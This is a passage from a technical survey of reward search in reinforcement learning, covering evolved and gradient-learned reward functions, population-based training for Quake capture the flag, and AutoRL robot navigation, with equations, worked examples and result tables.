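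The proportions of food and poison suggest that agents that liked poison could still gain energy overall. The world held up to 120 pieces of normal food and 40 of poison. An agent that ate them in that ratio would gain 3 units of energy from three normal pieces and lose at most 0.6 from one poisonous piece. Selection against eating poison was therefore probably weak, and a population can keep a clearly wrong reward when acting on it does little harm.

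### Rewards revised from experience

A fixed reward can become dangerous when the environment changes faster than selection can respond. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a faster method, in which each mother adjusts the rewards she passes on according to her own experience. An individual's own rewards stay fixed during its life.

Bailey's simulated animals eat plants, mate and carry objects in a three-dimensional world. They all share one policy, which keeps learning from their combined experience. Bailey initially set their rewards by hand at 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for each coin picked up, and −1 for dying early. The coins have no use, and collecting them takes time and energy.

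Along with these rewards, each animal inherits a record of how much of each type of reward to expect by a given age. When a female gives birth, the program compares what she has collected with that expectation. If she has collected more coins than expected, her offspring inherits a slightly higher reward for coins and a higher expectation, and both go down if she has collected fewer.

This rule contains no information about whether coins are useful. By itself it would reinforce any habit, because a mother who collects many coins has offspring that value coins even more. Reproduction corrects this: animals that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring, so over time more of the adjustments come from mothers who collected few.

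Bailey tested the method by steadily increasing the supply of coins from 10 to more than 100 every ten seconds. With fixed rewards, every population died out because the animals collected coins when they should have been eating and mating. Continued learning only delayed extinction, and letting body traits such as size evolve did not prevent it. With adjustable rewards and fixed body traits, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04.

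The original rewards already penalised early death and gave more reward for an offspring than for three coins, so, as Bailey notes, an animal could have received more reward by collecting fewer coins. The population died before it learned this. Reducing the reward for coins therefore helped for the same reason as the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, by making up for the limited time for learning.

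In other runs, Bailey turned the coins into vitamins, which add energy and make reproduction more likely, or into poison. The reward for vitamins rose to its maximum of 1, even in a population that had never encountered them. The reward for a weak poison fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison killed all 12 populations within about 6,100 seconds. The method also failed in all 12 runs in which the supply of coins rose quickly while body traits could also evolve. Adjusting rewards through births is faster than waiting for mutations, but still too slow for some changes.

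Because this search starts from a reward function that already works and directly rewards producing offspring, it provides less evidence than Kanagawa and Doya's simulation about how rewards for food could arise from nothing.

### Paying for copies of genes

In a simulation, a programmer can also skip the evolution of rewards and pay agents directly for spreading their genes. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reward of this kind. At each step, agent i receives

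rᵢ = sum of k(i, j) over all living agents j

where k(i, j) is the share of genes that i and j have in common. The sum includes agent i itself, which counts as 1. An agent with two living children that each share half its genes, and no other relatives, receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step.

When an agent dies, it receives one last reward, the discounted sum of all the kinship rewards it would have received from then on. Without this, it would have no incentive to act for its family's future after its death. If the two children live for ten more steps and γ is 0.9, the last reward is about 6.5. Waiting to observe the family's future would be slow, so the learning program estimates this reward from the surviving relatives' value estimates, weighted by kinship.

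In the terms used for reward search, this reward is objective-based, and the outer objective is the number of gene copies. Offspring are too rare to learn from, and the reward partly avoids this problem because agents receive it at every step for every living relative. An agent still has to work out which of its actions affected the number of relatives, which changes mostly because of what others do.

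Abrantes and colleagues tested the reward in a grid world where agents collect food, attack each other and reproduce. In one version of this world, children are exact genetic copies, so an agent's reward counts a relative's life as much as its own. The agents' behaviour went through four phases. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and violence within families rose because relatives met more often. They then learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take part of their stored food, which shortened the average life but allowed a larger population. These results came from a variant of the reward that gives more frequent feedback.

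Abrantes and colleagues compared their method, using the standard reward, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for good network weights. Agents trained with the gene-based reward lived longer and formed larger populations. When families trained by the two methods shared a world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which competitors keep changing. It also does not test whether a reward for gene copies is better than an evolved reward for food, because the CMA-ES agents had no reward to learn from during their lives.

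Abrantes and colleagues distinguish between a reward that is aligned with fitness and one that is optimal. Their reward is aligned because an agent that collects more of it spreads more copies of its genes. They do not claim that it is the best reward for getting a given learner to do this. A reward for food might work better for an agent that learns slowly or sees little, and nobody has compared the two in this simulated world.

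The reward also depends on knowledge that no animal has. To compute it, the program needs a complete list of living agents and their genes and, when an agent dies, an estimate of its family's future. Each agent observes how closely it is related to each neighbour, its own position, the size of its family and the total population. Abrantes and colleagues intend to remove the last three observations once agents have memory, but they accept that the reward can exist only in a simulation. Kanagawa and Doya's agents, by contrast, could compute their rewards from only what they ate and how hard they moved.

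## Adjusting the reward by gradient

Exhaustive search and simulated evolution test whole reward functions, without showing which part of a reward to change. When the agent learns by a known formula, a program can calculate how a small change to each adjustable number in the reward would alter what the agent learns, and how that would alter the outer score. The result is a gradient, a list with one slope for each number. The program then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the score.

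### The chain rule in two steps

Let θ (theta) be the numbers that define the agent's policy, such as neural network weights, and η (eta) the numbers that define its reward function. J_in(θ, η) is the agent's expected inner reward, and J_out(θ) is its expected score on the outer objective. J_out does not contain η, because the reward function affects the outer score only by changing the policy.

First the agent learns, by moving θ up the gradient of the inner reward with step size α:

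θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J_in(θ, η)

Then the outer loop moves η up the gradient of the outer score of the new policy, with step size β:

η′ = η + β ∇η J_out(θ′)

Since θ′ depends on η through the first equation, the chain rule splits the second gradient in two:

∇η J_out(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ ∇θ′ J_out(θ′)

The last factor is how much the outer score changes when the policy changes, and the factor before it is how much the policy update changes when the reward changes. Researchers call the product a meta-gradient or hypergradient, and they call the nested problem bilevel optimisation. The method can also tune things other than rewards. For example, *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to tune a coefficient in a policy's update.

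Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and takes action one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, p is one half. The inner rewards for the two actions, η₁ and η₂, are both zero. The outer objective gives 1 for action one and 0 for action two, so J_out = p.

The inner reward is J_in = pη₁ + (1 − p)η₂. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here, so a learning step of size 1 gives

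θ′ = 0.25 (η₁ − η₂)

With both rewards at zero, the agent learns nothing from this step, but the formula shows what it would have learned from other rewards. θ′ increases with η₁ at a rate of 0.25, and the outer score increases with θ′ at a rate of 0.25, so the outer score increases with η₁ at a rate of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. For η₂ the rate is −0.0625. As a check, setting η₁ to 0.1 gives θ′ = 0.025 and p = 0.50625, an increase of 0.00625.

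The slope shrinks as the policy becomes more deterministic. If the agent takes action one 99% of the time, each factor falls to about 0.01 and the product to about 0.0001. The same happens if it takes action one only 1% of the time. This second case is more of a problem because the reward hardly changes even though the agent is almost always wrong.

In a real task, the program estimates both factors from recorded episodes. The agent makes each action more likely in proportion to the inner reward that followed it. The program therefore raises a number in the reward function if a higher value would have increased the inner reward for actions that served the outer objective. A reward for drinking can grow this way even though the outer objective rewards only eating.

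### Through a planner

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg and colleagues applied this idea to agents that plan ahead, like those in the foraging world. Such an agent uses its reward function to choose each move, so the weights in that function are also the parameters of its policy.

A planner that always takes the best action causes a difficulty, because a tiny change in the reward usually leaves its choice the same and the slope is then zero. Sorg and colleagues let the agent choose at random instead, with a strong preference for actions of high planned value, so that the probabilities change smoothly. The slope of a planned value follows nearly the same recursion as the value itself:

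∇Q(s, a, d) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q(s′, b*, d − 1)

Here b* is the best next action in the plan, and all slopes are with respect to the reward weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the recursion adds up how much of each feature the plan would collect. A plan that passes many long-unvisited squares has a steep slope for the recency weight, so raising that weight makes the agent more likely to choose that plan. If the agent then tends to find worms, the weight goes up. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

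Sorg and colleagues tested this in a foraging world where moves sometimes failed and six steps of planning were enough to reach any worm. Agents started with the objective-based reward and adjusted it as they foraged. They ate more than agents that kept the original reward at every planning depth below six, but adjusting the reward gave no benefit at depth six.

One version of the reward had 324 weights, one for each combination of observation and action. With it, agents approached the best possible rate of eating within 5,000 steps at every planning depth. Another version, based on recency, had fewer weights to learn. It reached a near-optimal rate sooner at depths three to five, but it could express fewer policies and fell short of that rate at depths below three.

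In another experiment, the agents planned with a false model of the world that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning a good reward took more than ten times as long as with an accurate model, and agents that planned further ahead learned more slowly. All of them still eventually ate at the best rate, because a reward this detailed can make a planner follow any policy, even with a false model.

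Sorg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method settles at a stable point. This is typically a local optimum, a reward that no small change would improve, although a very different one might be better. They chose the step size separately for each planning depth, and the 5,000 steps do not include the runs used to tune it.

### Through a lifetime of learning

An agent that learns is harder to differentiate than one that only plans, because each reward changes the agent's estimates, which change its next actions and so its later estimates. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) handled this with backpropagation through time. Their program recorded a whole lifetime, then worked backwards from the last step to the first, calculating how the final fitness depended on each estimate and how each estimate depended on the reward. The agent used a version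 of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, that averages over the agent's likely next actions instead of assuming the best one.

The gradient method was tested on Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, starting from random rewards. In Boxes, it took 30 lifetimes to find a reward that scored a total fitness of 13,833 in these tests. The best of the 54,000 candidates compared in the exhaustive search scored 13,374, and a simple reward for eating scored 11,847. In Hungry-Thirsty, the gradient method needed more than 100 lifetimes and did slightly worse than the best reward from the exhaustive search, but it ran in minutes instead of hours.

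The small lead in Boxes is weak evidence about which search is better, because the exhaustive search had selected its reward for a Q-learner. The saving in lifetimes is more convincing.

Agents with the gradient-based reward ate well early on but levelled off at a lower rate than the other agents, because they did very well in some layouts of the boxes and failed to learn in others. Dabney and Barto attribute this to the outer objective. It counts the total number of meals in a lifetime, so a fast start in some layouts can make up for failure in others. They also question whether running between the boxes is generally the best policy. In half of the layouts the boxes are 10 or 15 steps apart, and an open box will probably close before the agent can walk that far.

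Another test, in a three-room world with a fixed goal, shows that accurate predictions can make poor rewards. When Dabney and Barto rewarded agents with the true long-run value of each state, the agents did worse than with random negative rewards, apparently because they could collect reward by circling among valuable states without reaching the goal. The gradient method found a reward that worked as well as a shaping reward built from the same values, without solving the task first.

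Three weaknesses appeared even in these small worlds. The gradients tended to vanish or grow out of control as the program carried them back through many steps. Local optima became more common in the harder worlds. A lifetime without any meals has no gradient at all, since no part of it can be credited with success. This happened so often in Hungry-Thirsty that Dabney and Barto returned to trial and error, changing the reward at random after each such lifetime.

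### Learned rewards in Atari and MuJoCo

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied the idea to neural networks and replaced the fixed reward with one that changes as the policy learns. Their method, LIRPG, runs the inner and outer loops together within a single lifetime. After each policy update, it uses the chain rule to differentiate through that update and adjust the reward. The policy learns from the game's own reward plus a small multiple of the learned reward, which LIRPG adjusts only to increase the game's own reward.

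Strictly, the chain rule requires two sets of episodes, one from before the policy update and one from after it. Zheng and colleagues reused the first set and gave more weight to actions that the update had made more likely.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The reward network received the last four screen images and produced a number between −1 and 1 for each action. Agents with the learned reward scored higher than ordinary agents in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. In all but two games, they also beat agents that received a constant bonus for staying alive. However, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Some of the advantage may come from this tuning.

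The second test was fairer in this respect because it used the same settings for every task. Simulated bodies in the physics program MuJoCo had to learn to move, but they received their accumulated reward only once every 20 steps, which made it hard to tell which movements had produced it. The learned reward, given at every step, improved results for four of the five bodies but worsened them for the four-legged "ant".

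Zheng and colleagues then trained the policies on the learned reward alone. The policies did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five bodies, worse on one and better on one. The learned reward had therefore captured enough of the outer objective to replace it, at least while the outer loop kept correcting the learned reward.

This arrangement also makes the agent learn from a reward that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma lists how the speed of a reward's adaptation relates to the learner's stability as one of the field's unresolved questions.

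### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

A reward that is adjusted as one agent learns is of limited use to the next agent. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the original problem of finding one reward function that serves many untrained agents. Each agent began its lifetime with a random policy and a randomly drawn task. It updated its policy using only the learned reward, and the outer objective was the total task reward it collected over its lifetime.

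The reward function was a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information from one step to the next. It received the history of the agent's entire life, including earlier episodes, so that the same action could earn different rewards at different ages. Zheng and colleagues trained it in four small grid worlds:

| World | The task | Behaviour that the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
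| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal that stays in one place for 200 episodes | Visit new places until finding the goal, then keep returning to it |
| Random ABC | Choose among three objects whose values differ between lifetimes | Try A and C, avoid B, then settle on the better of A and C |
| Key-Box | Fetch a key, which is worth nothing, before opening a box | Take the key first, then explore the boxes |
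| Non-stationary ABC | Choose among objects when A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Become less committed to the current favourite shortly before each swap |

In Random ABC, object B was never worth more than zero in any lifetime, so the reward could discourage it from the start. A could be worth anything from −1 to 1 and C anything from 0 to 0.5, so the agent had to try both. Singh and colleagues had predicted that the reward would capture what holds across lifetimes and leave the agent to learn what varies. Here, though, the reward function also stored what the agent had learned during its lifetime, because the policy had no memory of earlier episodes. The recency reward did much the same for the agent looking for a hidden worm.

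The learned reward in Key-Box is the clearest example of a proxy. Agents trained with it explored almost as well as possible, while agents that received only the task reward never learned to open a box.

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward also did better than a standard bonus for visiting rarely visited places. The bonus kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it, whereas the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, since there was never a second goal to find.

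Zheng and colleagues tested whether the rewards were useful to other learners. They gave the reward learned in Random ABC to agents whose controls were reversed and to agents that could also move diagonally, and both learned well from it. The reward depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. It also helped Q-learners, although the training had used only agents that adjust their policies directly.

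This seems to conflict with Booth and colleagues' finding that the ranking of rewards hardly carries over between learners, but a reward can be useful to many learners without being optimal for each. Zheng and colleagues compared the transferred reward with the plain task reward, not with the best reward for a Q-learner.

They also compared the learned reward with RL², a method that passes on a trained policy with memory rather than a reward. RL² did better while the controls stayed the same, because its agents were competent from the start, while agents with the learned reward had to learn everything else from scratch. When the controls were reversed, RL² did poorly.

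### Why short look-ahead favours quick gains

A lifetime in these experiments could include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only five. To compensate, they trained a second network to estimate how much task reward the rest of the lifetime would bring. When they replaced this lifetime estimate with the return from the current episode, results became worse in three of the four worlds. Trying an object of unknown value may reduce the return in one episode but improve it in the next forty, and an outer objective that covers only the current episode leaves out those later gains.

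The same problem affects other uses of meta-gradients. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used them to tune the learning rate of neural networks. Even with a look-ahead of 100 updates, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. Small steps settle quickly, so they score well after 100 updates, but they make slow progress over a full training run.

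For rewards, the worst case would be something like the childhood condition in Boxes, where opening empty boxes brings a benefit only after 10,000 steps. A gradient computed over only five updates would not reflect this benefit unless it included a separate estimate of later outcomes.

However, a longer look-ahead does not reliably solve the problem. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports that differentiating through an entire shortened training run helped substantially on simple datasets but made little difference on a dataset of clothing images. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) points out that the error from cutting the calculation short need not shrink steadily as the look-ahead grows.

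The shorter calculation sometimes gives better results. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found that truncation kept gradients from exploding and avoided local optima that trapped a method with more information. They study a variant of the problem in which the outer program has no access to the learner's reward and has to infer it from behaviour. Whether the reward includes a shaping term, which would distort the gradient, cannot be determined from behaviour. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that these distortions cancel if the program combines estimates from sufficiently varied environments.

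### Memory, and a shortcut

Differentiating through many updates also takes memory, because the program has to store the data needed to retrace each one. For a policy with a million four-byte parameters, storing five versions takes 20 megabytes and storing 10,000 takes 40 gigabytes, not counting the recorded episodes.

There is a shortcut if the agent learns until its policy stops changing. At that end point, θ*, the inner gradient is zero. A slightly different reward would put the zero in a slightly different place, and the size of the shift does not depend on the path that led there:

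∂θ*/∂η = −H⁻¹ ∂²J_in/∂θ∂η

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J_in with respect to θ. As it stands, learning in the two-action example has no end point, because any difference between the rewards pushes θ up or down forever. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses a common remedy, which is to add a bonus for keeping the policy random. If this bonus has weight τ, learning ends at θ* = (η₁ − η₂)/τ. With τ = 1, raising η₁ from zero improves the outer score at a rate of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. This is four times the earlier figure because it includes everything the agent eventually learns, not only one step.

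For a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so practical methods avoid constructing it in full. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) presents a version whose time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Reducing time and memory further is a main aim of recent work. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in their setting, where the outer objective is to match an expert's behaviour, H is proportional to a matrix that is easier to approximate. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that uses no second derivatives, with reward shaping and the fine-tuning of language models as applications.

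The shortcut measures only the final policy, not how long learning takes, which is a limitation for reward search. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty was valuable because it made agents learn sooner. If an agent would reach the same final policy without the penalty, this kind of gradient does not capture that benefit.

### Reading a learned reward

The best reward found by exhaustive search in Hungry-Thirsty consists of four numbers, and it is easy to see that they penalise thirst. The reward in the Atari experiments is a multi-layer network that converts screen images into numbers. Zheng and colleagues examined it by recording 100,000 steps of play in each game. The reward for most actions varied considerably during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agents also tended to choose actions with higher average rewards, but neither finding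 shows what in the game the network rewarded.

The analysis of the grid worlds was far more informative, partly because the researchers had designed each world around one lesson and knew what to look for. They could plot the reward for walking to A, B or C and compare it with the sensible plan. Nobody has such a plan for most real tasks, so a designer may know that a learned reward produces high scores without being able to tell which proxy it contains.

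### Gradients compared with trial and error

The main advantage of gradients is that one lifetime provides a slope for every number in the reward. Estimating slopes for 324 weights by trial requires changing each weight in turn, which takes at least 325 lifetimes per step, and many more if luck affects the scores. Sorg makes a similar objection to genetic search, which is more efficient than trying every candidate but still needs a separate lifetime for each candidate it tries and ignores what the designer knows about the agent.

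Gradient methods can still require a lot of simulation. Zheng and colleagues averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes to reduce noise and updated the reward 200,000 times. With their Key-Box settings, this comes to about a billion simulated steps for one small grid world.

Small steps can also be a disadvantage. In the two-action example, raising η₁ to 0.1 makes the agent choose action one 50.6% of the time instead of 50%, and detecting that difference by counting would take about 50,000 choices under each reward. A trial-and-error search can jump to η₁ = 4. After one learning step, the agent then chooses action one 73% of the time, a difference that a few dozen choices are enough to detect. Such jumps can also move a search out of a local optimum.

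A gradient method can tune a network with many thousands of weights, but it cannot add a new sensor reading or rewrite the reward as a different program, because these changes are not continuous. Trial-and-error search can do both. It also works without access to the learner's update formula, which a gradient method needs to apply the chain rule. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) loosens this requirement by differentiating through a simplified stand-in for the learner, so that the resulting rule for adjusting the reward can be used with any agent.

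Trial and error can handle long look-ahead because it needs only the final result. OpenAI gave this as a reason for using an evolutionary outer loop in a 2018 system that evolved the whole formula an agent learns from, not only its reward. The outer loop could select for performance after training instead of short-term returns.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) keeps the chain rule but uses it to improve the policy. It trains an exploring policy on each of several intrinsic rewards, then passes the gradient of the task reward back through those updates to a shared base policy. *InterReal* (2026), which teaches robots to handle objects by imitating recorded movements, uses a second reinforcement learner to adjust the weights of the reward. This learner earns its own reward whenever the robot's tracking error falls, so it gets feedback throughout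 training without differentiating through the robot's learning.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to an evolutionary outer loop. Agents train in one set of environments, and the search selects the shaping parameters by a separate validation score, to find rewards whose policies also work in unseen environments.

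## Evolved rewards in a video game and on mobile robots

Testing a candidate reward in Hungry-Thirsty takes a brief simulation, but a robot controller can need half a day of training before researchers can evaluate its reward. Researchers who wanted to evolve rewards for larger agents had to test far fewer candidates or find a way to test them without training every agent from scratch.

### Rewards as small programs

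Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, took the first step away from exhaustive search. He returned to the small Hungry-Thirsty world and replaced the grid of candidate values with genetic programming. Each candidate is a small program that takes the variables describing the agent's situation and returns a number. The search builds each new generation mainly from the programs whose agents gained the most fitness. Bai and colleagues explain that genetic programming treats programs as data when cutting and recombining them, and as code when running them.

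One can draw such a program as a tree, with operations at the forks and variables or constants at the tips. In an invented example, H is 1 when the agent is hungry and 0 otherwise, T does the same for thirst, and Y is the agent's row in the grid. Two parent programs might be:

- 0.5 − 0.51 × H
- (0.5 − 0.04 × T) × Y

Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from the other. If the bracketed part of the second program replaces the 0.5 in the first, the child is (0.5 − 0.04 × T) − 0.51 × H. This gives a reward of −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it is only hungry. These are the best two values from the exhaustive search, and neither parent had both. Mutation replaces a branch with a random one. For instance, it might turn T into Y, which would remove the thirst penalty.

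Niekum used PushGP, which represents a program as a list of instructions that operate on a stack, or pile of values. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back there. If the stack holds too few inputs, the instruction does nothing, so a program still runs after being cut at an arbitrary point.

Agents with the evolved reward gained more fitness than agents with either the objective-based reward or the best reward from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes the advantage over the exhaustive search to the program being able to use any values, not only those on a grid. When the program could also read the agent's position, the search fell behind for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward. Position can be useful even though the food moves between lifetimes, because food and water are always in corners.

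Niekum then added irrelevant variables, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and progress slowed only a little. A program can leave such variables out, but an exhaustive search of reward tables would have fared much worse. Two such variables turn the four combinations of hunger and thirst into 100 situations, and giving each situation one of five values produces 5¹⁰⁰ possible tables.

The gains were modest. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expect the search to be most useful in varied environments, in changing environments, and when agents have short lifetimes. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper for a bibliography of genetic programming, noted that the improvement seemed slight in unchanging worlds and larger when the world changed or the agents had short lifetimes. This fits the view that a reward found by search compensates for an agent's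 limits.

### Thirteen weights for capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. A player takes the flag from the opposing team's base and carries it home, but the capture counts only if their own team's flag is there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

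The agents saw only the screen, at 84 by 84 pixels, and chose one of 540 combined movements 15 times a second. The map was different in every game. The outer objective was the probability that the agent's team would win, but an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Each game gave one result for 4,500 decisions, and at first almost none of those decisions affected it.

Each agent therefore learned from its own table of weights on 13 game events. In symbols, if ρₜ is the event at step t and w(ρₜ) the weight that the agent's table gives it, the two loops are:

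- inner loop: adjust the policy to increase 𝔼[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]
- outer loop: adjust w to increase the probability that the team wins

Quake has its own points for some of these events, which served as the hand-designed alternative:

| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the agent's starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
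| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | + |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | 0 | − |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | 0 | − |

The researchers chose the signs, and the program drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

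### Train, compare, copy, mutate

Training one agent took about 450,000 games. A search that trained 1,000 candidates from scratch would have needed 450 million. Jaderberg and colleagues instead used population-based training, which changes the rewards while the agents are still learning:

1. **Train.** Thirty agents learn in parallel, each from its own weights. The program draws one agent at random for each game and fills the other three places with agents that are likely to be of similar skill.
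2. **Compare.** From time to time, the program pairs an agent with another and estimates how often a team made up of the first would beat a team made up of the second. The estimate comes from Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, based on the training games. A gap of about 74 points between two agents gives the stronger team a 70% chance, the figure that the paper uses as its threshold for copying.
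3. **Copy.** The losing agent takes over the better agent's policy, its event weights and its learning settings, such as the learning rate.
4. **Mutate.** Each copied weight or setting has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again, so that it has time to learn from the new values.

A 20% change cannot reverse a weight's sign, so the search could adjust the size of the penalty for being tagged but could not turn it into a reward. A weight could still change considerably, since four increases in a row would double it.

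Offspring inherit the policy along with the reward, unlike in Singh and colleagues' scheme, which is why the method needs so much less computation. The drawback is that inherited skills can hide poor weights, an effect called shielding that also occurred in Ackley and Littman's simulated organisms.

The weights keep changing during training, so the method produces a series of reward functions. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) stress in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* that the method finds a schedule of settings instead of a fixed set. In capture the flag, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled, and late in training the agents spent more time defending their base. That order makes sense, because an agent that cannot yet find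 a flag has little use for subtle defence. For the same reason, the final weights may not suit an agent that is just starting to learn.

The method selects agents by how well they play now. Bai and colleagues point out that it may therefore discard "late bloomers", whose settings would have led to better play later. Gradient methods that look only a few updates ahead have the same bias. A later variant, FIRE PBT, favours agents that improve quickly and keeps separate subpopulations to maintain variety.

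### What the evolved rewards added

The full agents differed from ordinary ones in several ways, including a memory that worked at two speeds, so their overall success is poor evidence about rewards. The useful comparison is between two populations without the two-speed memory, one that learned from Quake's points and one that evolved its own weights. Jaderberg and colleagues sent pairs of trained agents to collect flags on new maps without any opponents, a task that none of the agents in this table had trained for:

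| Agent | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against copies of itself | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population-based training | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population-based training | Evolved weights | 23 |
| Population-based training, two-speed memory | Evolved weights | 37 |
| Scripted bots that came with the game | None | 14 |

Evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23 (64%). The memory added even more. This is a clean comparison of rewards, but it tests the outer objective only indirectly. That objective was to beat another team, whereas a game without opponents measures how well two agents find their way and share the work. Quake's points are also not a strong baseline, because the game's makers chose them for a human scoreboard and they assign no value to events such as losing a flag. A designer who had spent a month adjusting 13 numbers might have closed some of the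 gap.

The full agents played better than their human opponents. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players. After 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map, but won only a quarter of their games on new maps. Fast reactions explain part of the agents' advantage, but Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that strong human players still won only 21% of games against agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late.

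### Six weights for a mobile robot

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google, 2018) applies reward search to a wheeled robot that has to cross an office building without hitting anything. The robot's laser scanner covers 220 degrees, so it cannot see behind itself. In one task, point to point, it learns to drive to a goal several metres away, perhaps round a corner. In the other, path following, it learns to keep to a route marked by waypoints.

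The outer objective was whether the robot reached the goal in the first task, and the share of waypoints it reached in the second. The reward was a weighted sum of simpler terms that gave feedback at every step. AutoRL trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. The first 100 used random reward weights. An evolutionary algorithm (CMA-ES) then proposed new sets of weights near those that had scored well, and adjusted how widely the new sets varied.

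Each agent trained for five million steps, which took about 12 hours, and the whole search took 12 days. The robot makes five decisions a second, so the same 1,000 trials would have taken more than 30 years on a physical robot.

The winning weights were:

| What the reward responds to | Point to point | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or the next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
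| A collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Each metre of free space to the nearest obstacle | +0.671 | not in the list |
| Being within 0.53 metres of an obstacle | not in the list | −4.769 |
| Turning, per radian per second | −0.153 | not in the list |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | not in the list |

Again, the size of a weight is a poor guide to the importance of what it rewards or penalises. In path following, a collision carries by far the largest penalty. In the point-to-point task, the penalty for a collision is smaller than the penalty for a single time step, presumably because the reward for free space already keeps the robot away from walls.

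These weights would also be risky to give to a perfect maximiser. A robot that stops two metres from the goal, with two metres of free space around it, receives −0.446 − 0.666 + 1.342 = 0.23 per step. After 70 steps, or 14 seconds, it would have collected about as much reward as it would get for reaching the goal, if later rewards are not discounted. The trained robots mostly drove to the goal instead. The search had selected the reward based on how its own learners behaved with it in a building with few open spaces.

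For path following, the search also chose the distance between waypoints and how close the robot had to get to a waypoint for it to count as reached. Chiang and colleagues found that the agents learned good behaviour only when the search included these two distances. They think the search in effect rewarded whatever accuracy the robot could achieve with its noisy sensors.

AutoRL then fixed the reward weights and ran a second search, this time over the size of the neural networks. The second search used the new proxy reward as its objective, selecting the networks that collected the most of it rather than those that reached the most goals. This seems to have caused no problems, but the second search had no protection against loopholes in the reward chosen by the first.

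### Results in simulation and in an office

| Task and measure | Without the search | After both searches |
|---|---|---|
| Point to point, outer objective in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Point to point, success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Path following, outer objective in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Path following, success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The new buildings were simulations made from real floor plans, and the robot had more time there than in training, so results there are not comparable with those from training. The gains in training were large. In new buildings, the gain over a hand-tuned reward was about ten percentage points for path following and only 2.5 for point to point. The improvements of 23% and 26% in the paper's summary are over other methods, such as conventional planners. Since the table compares agents after both searches, some of the gain may come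 from better networks.

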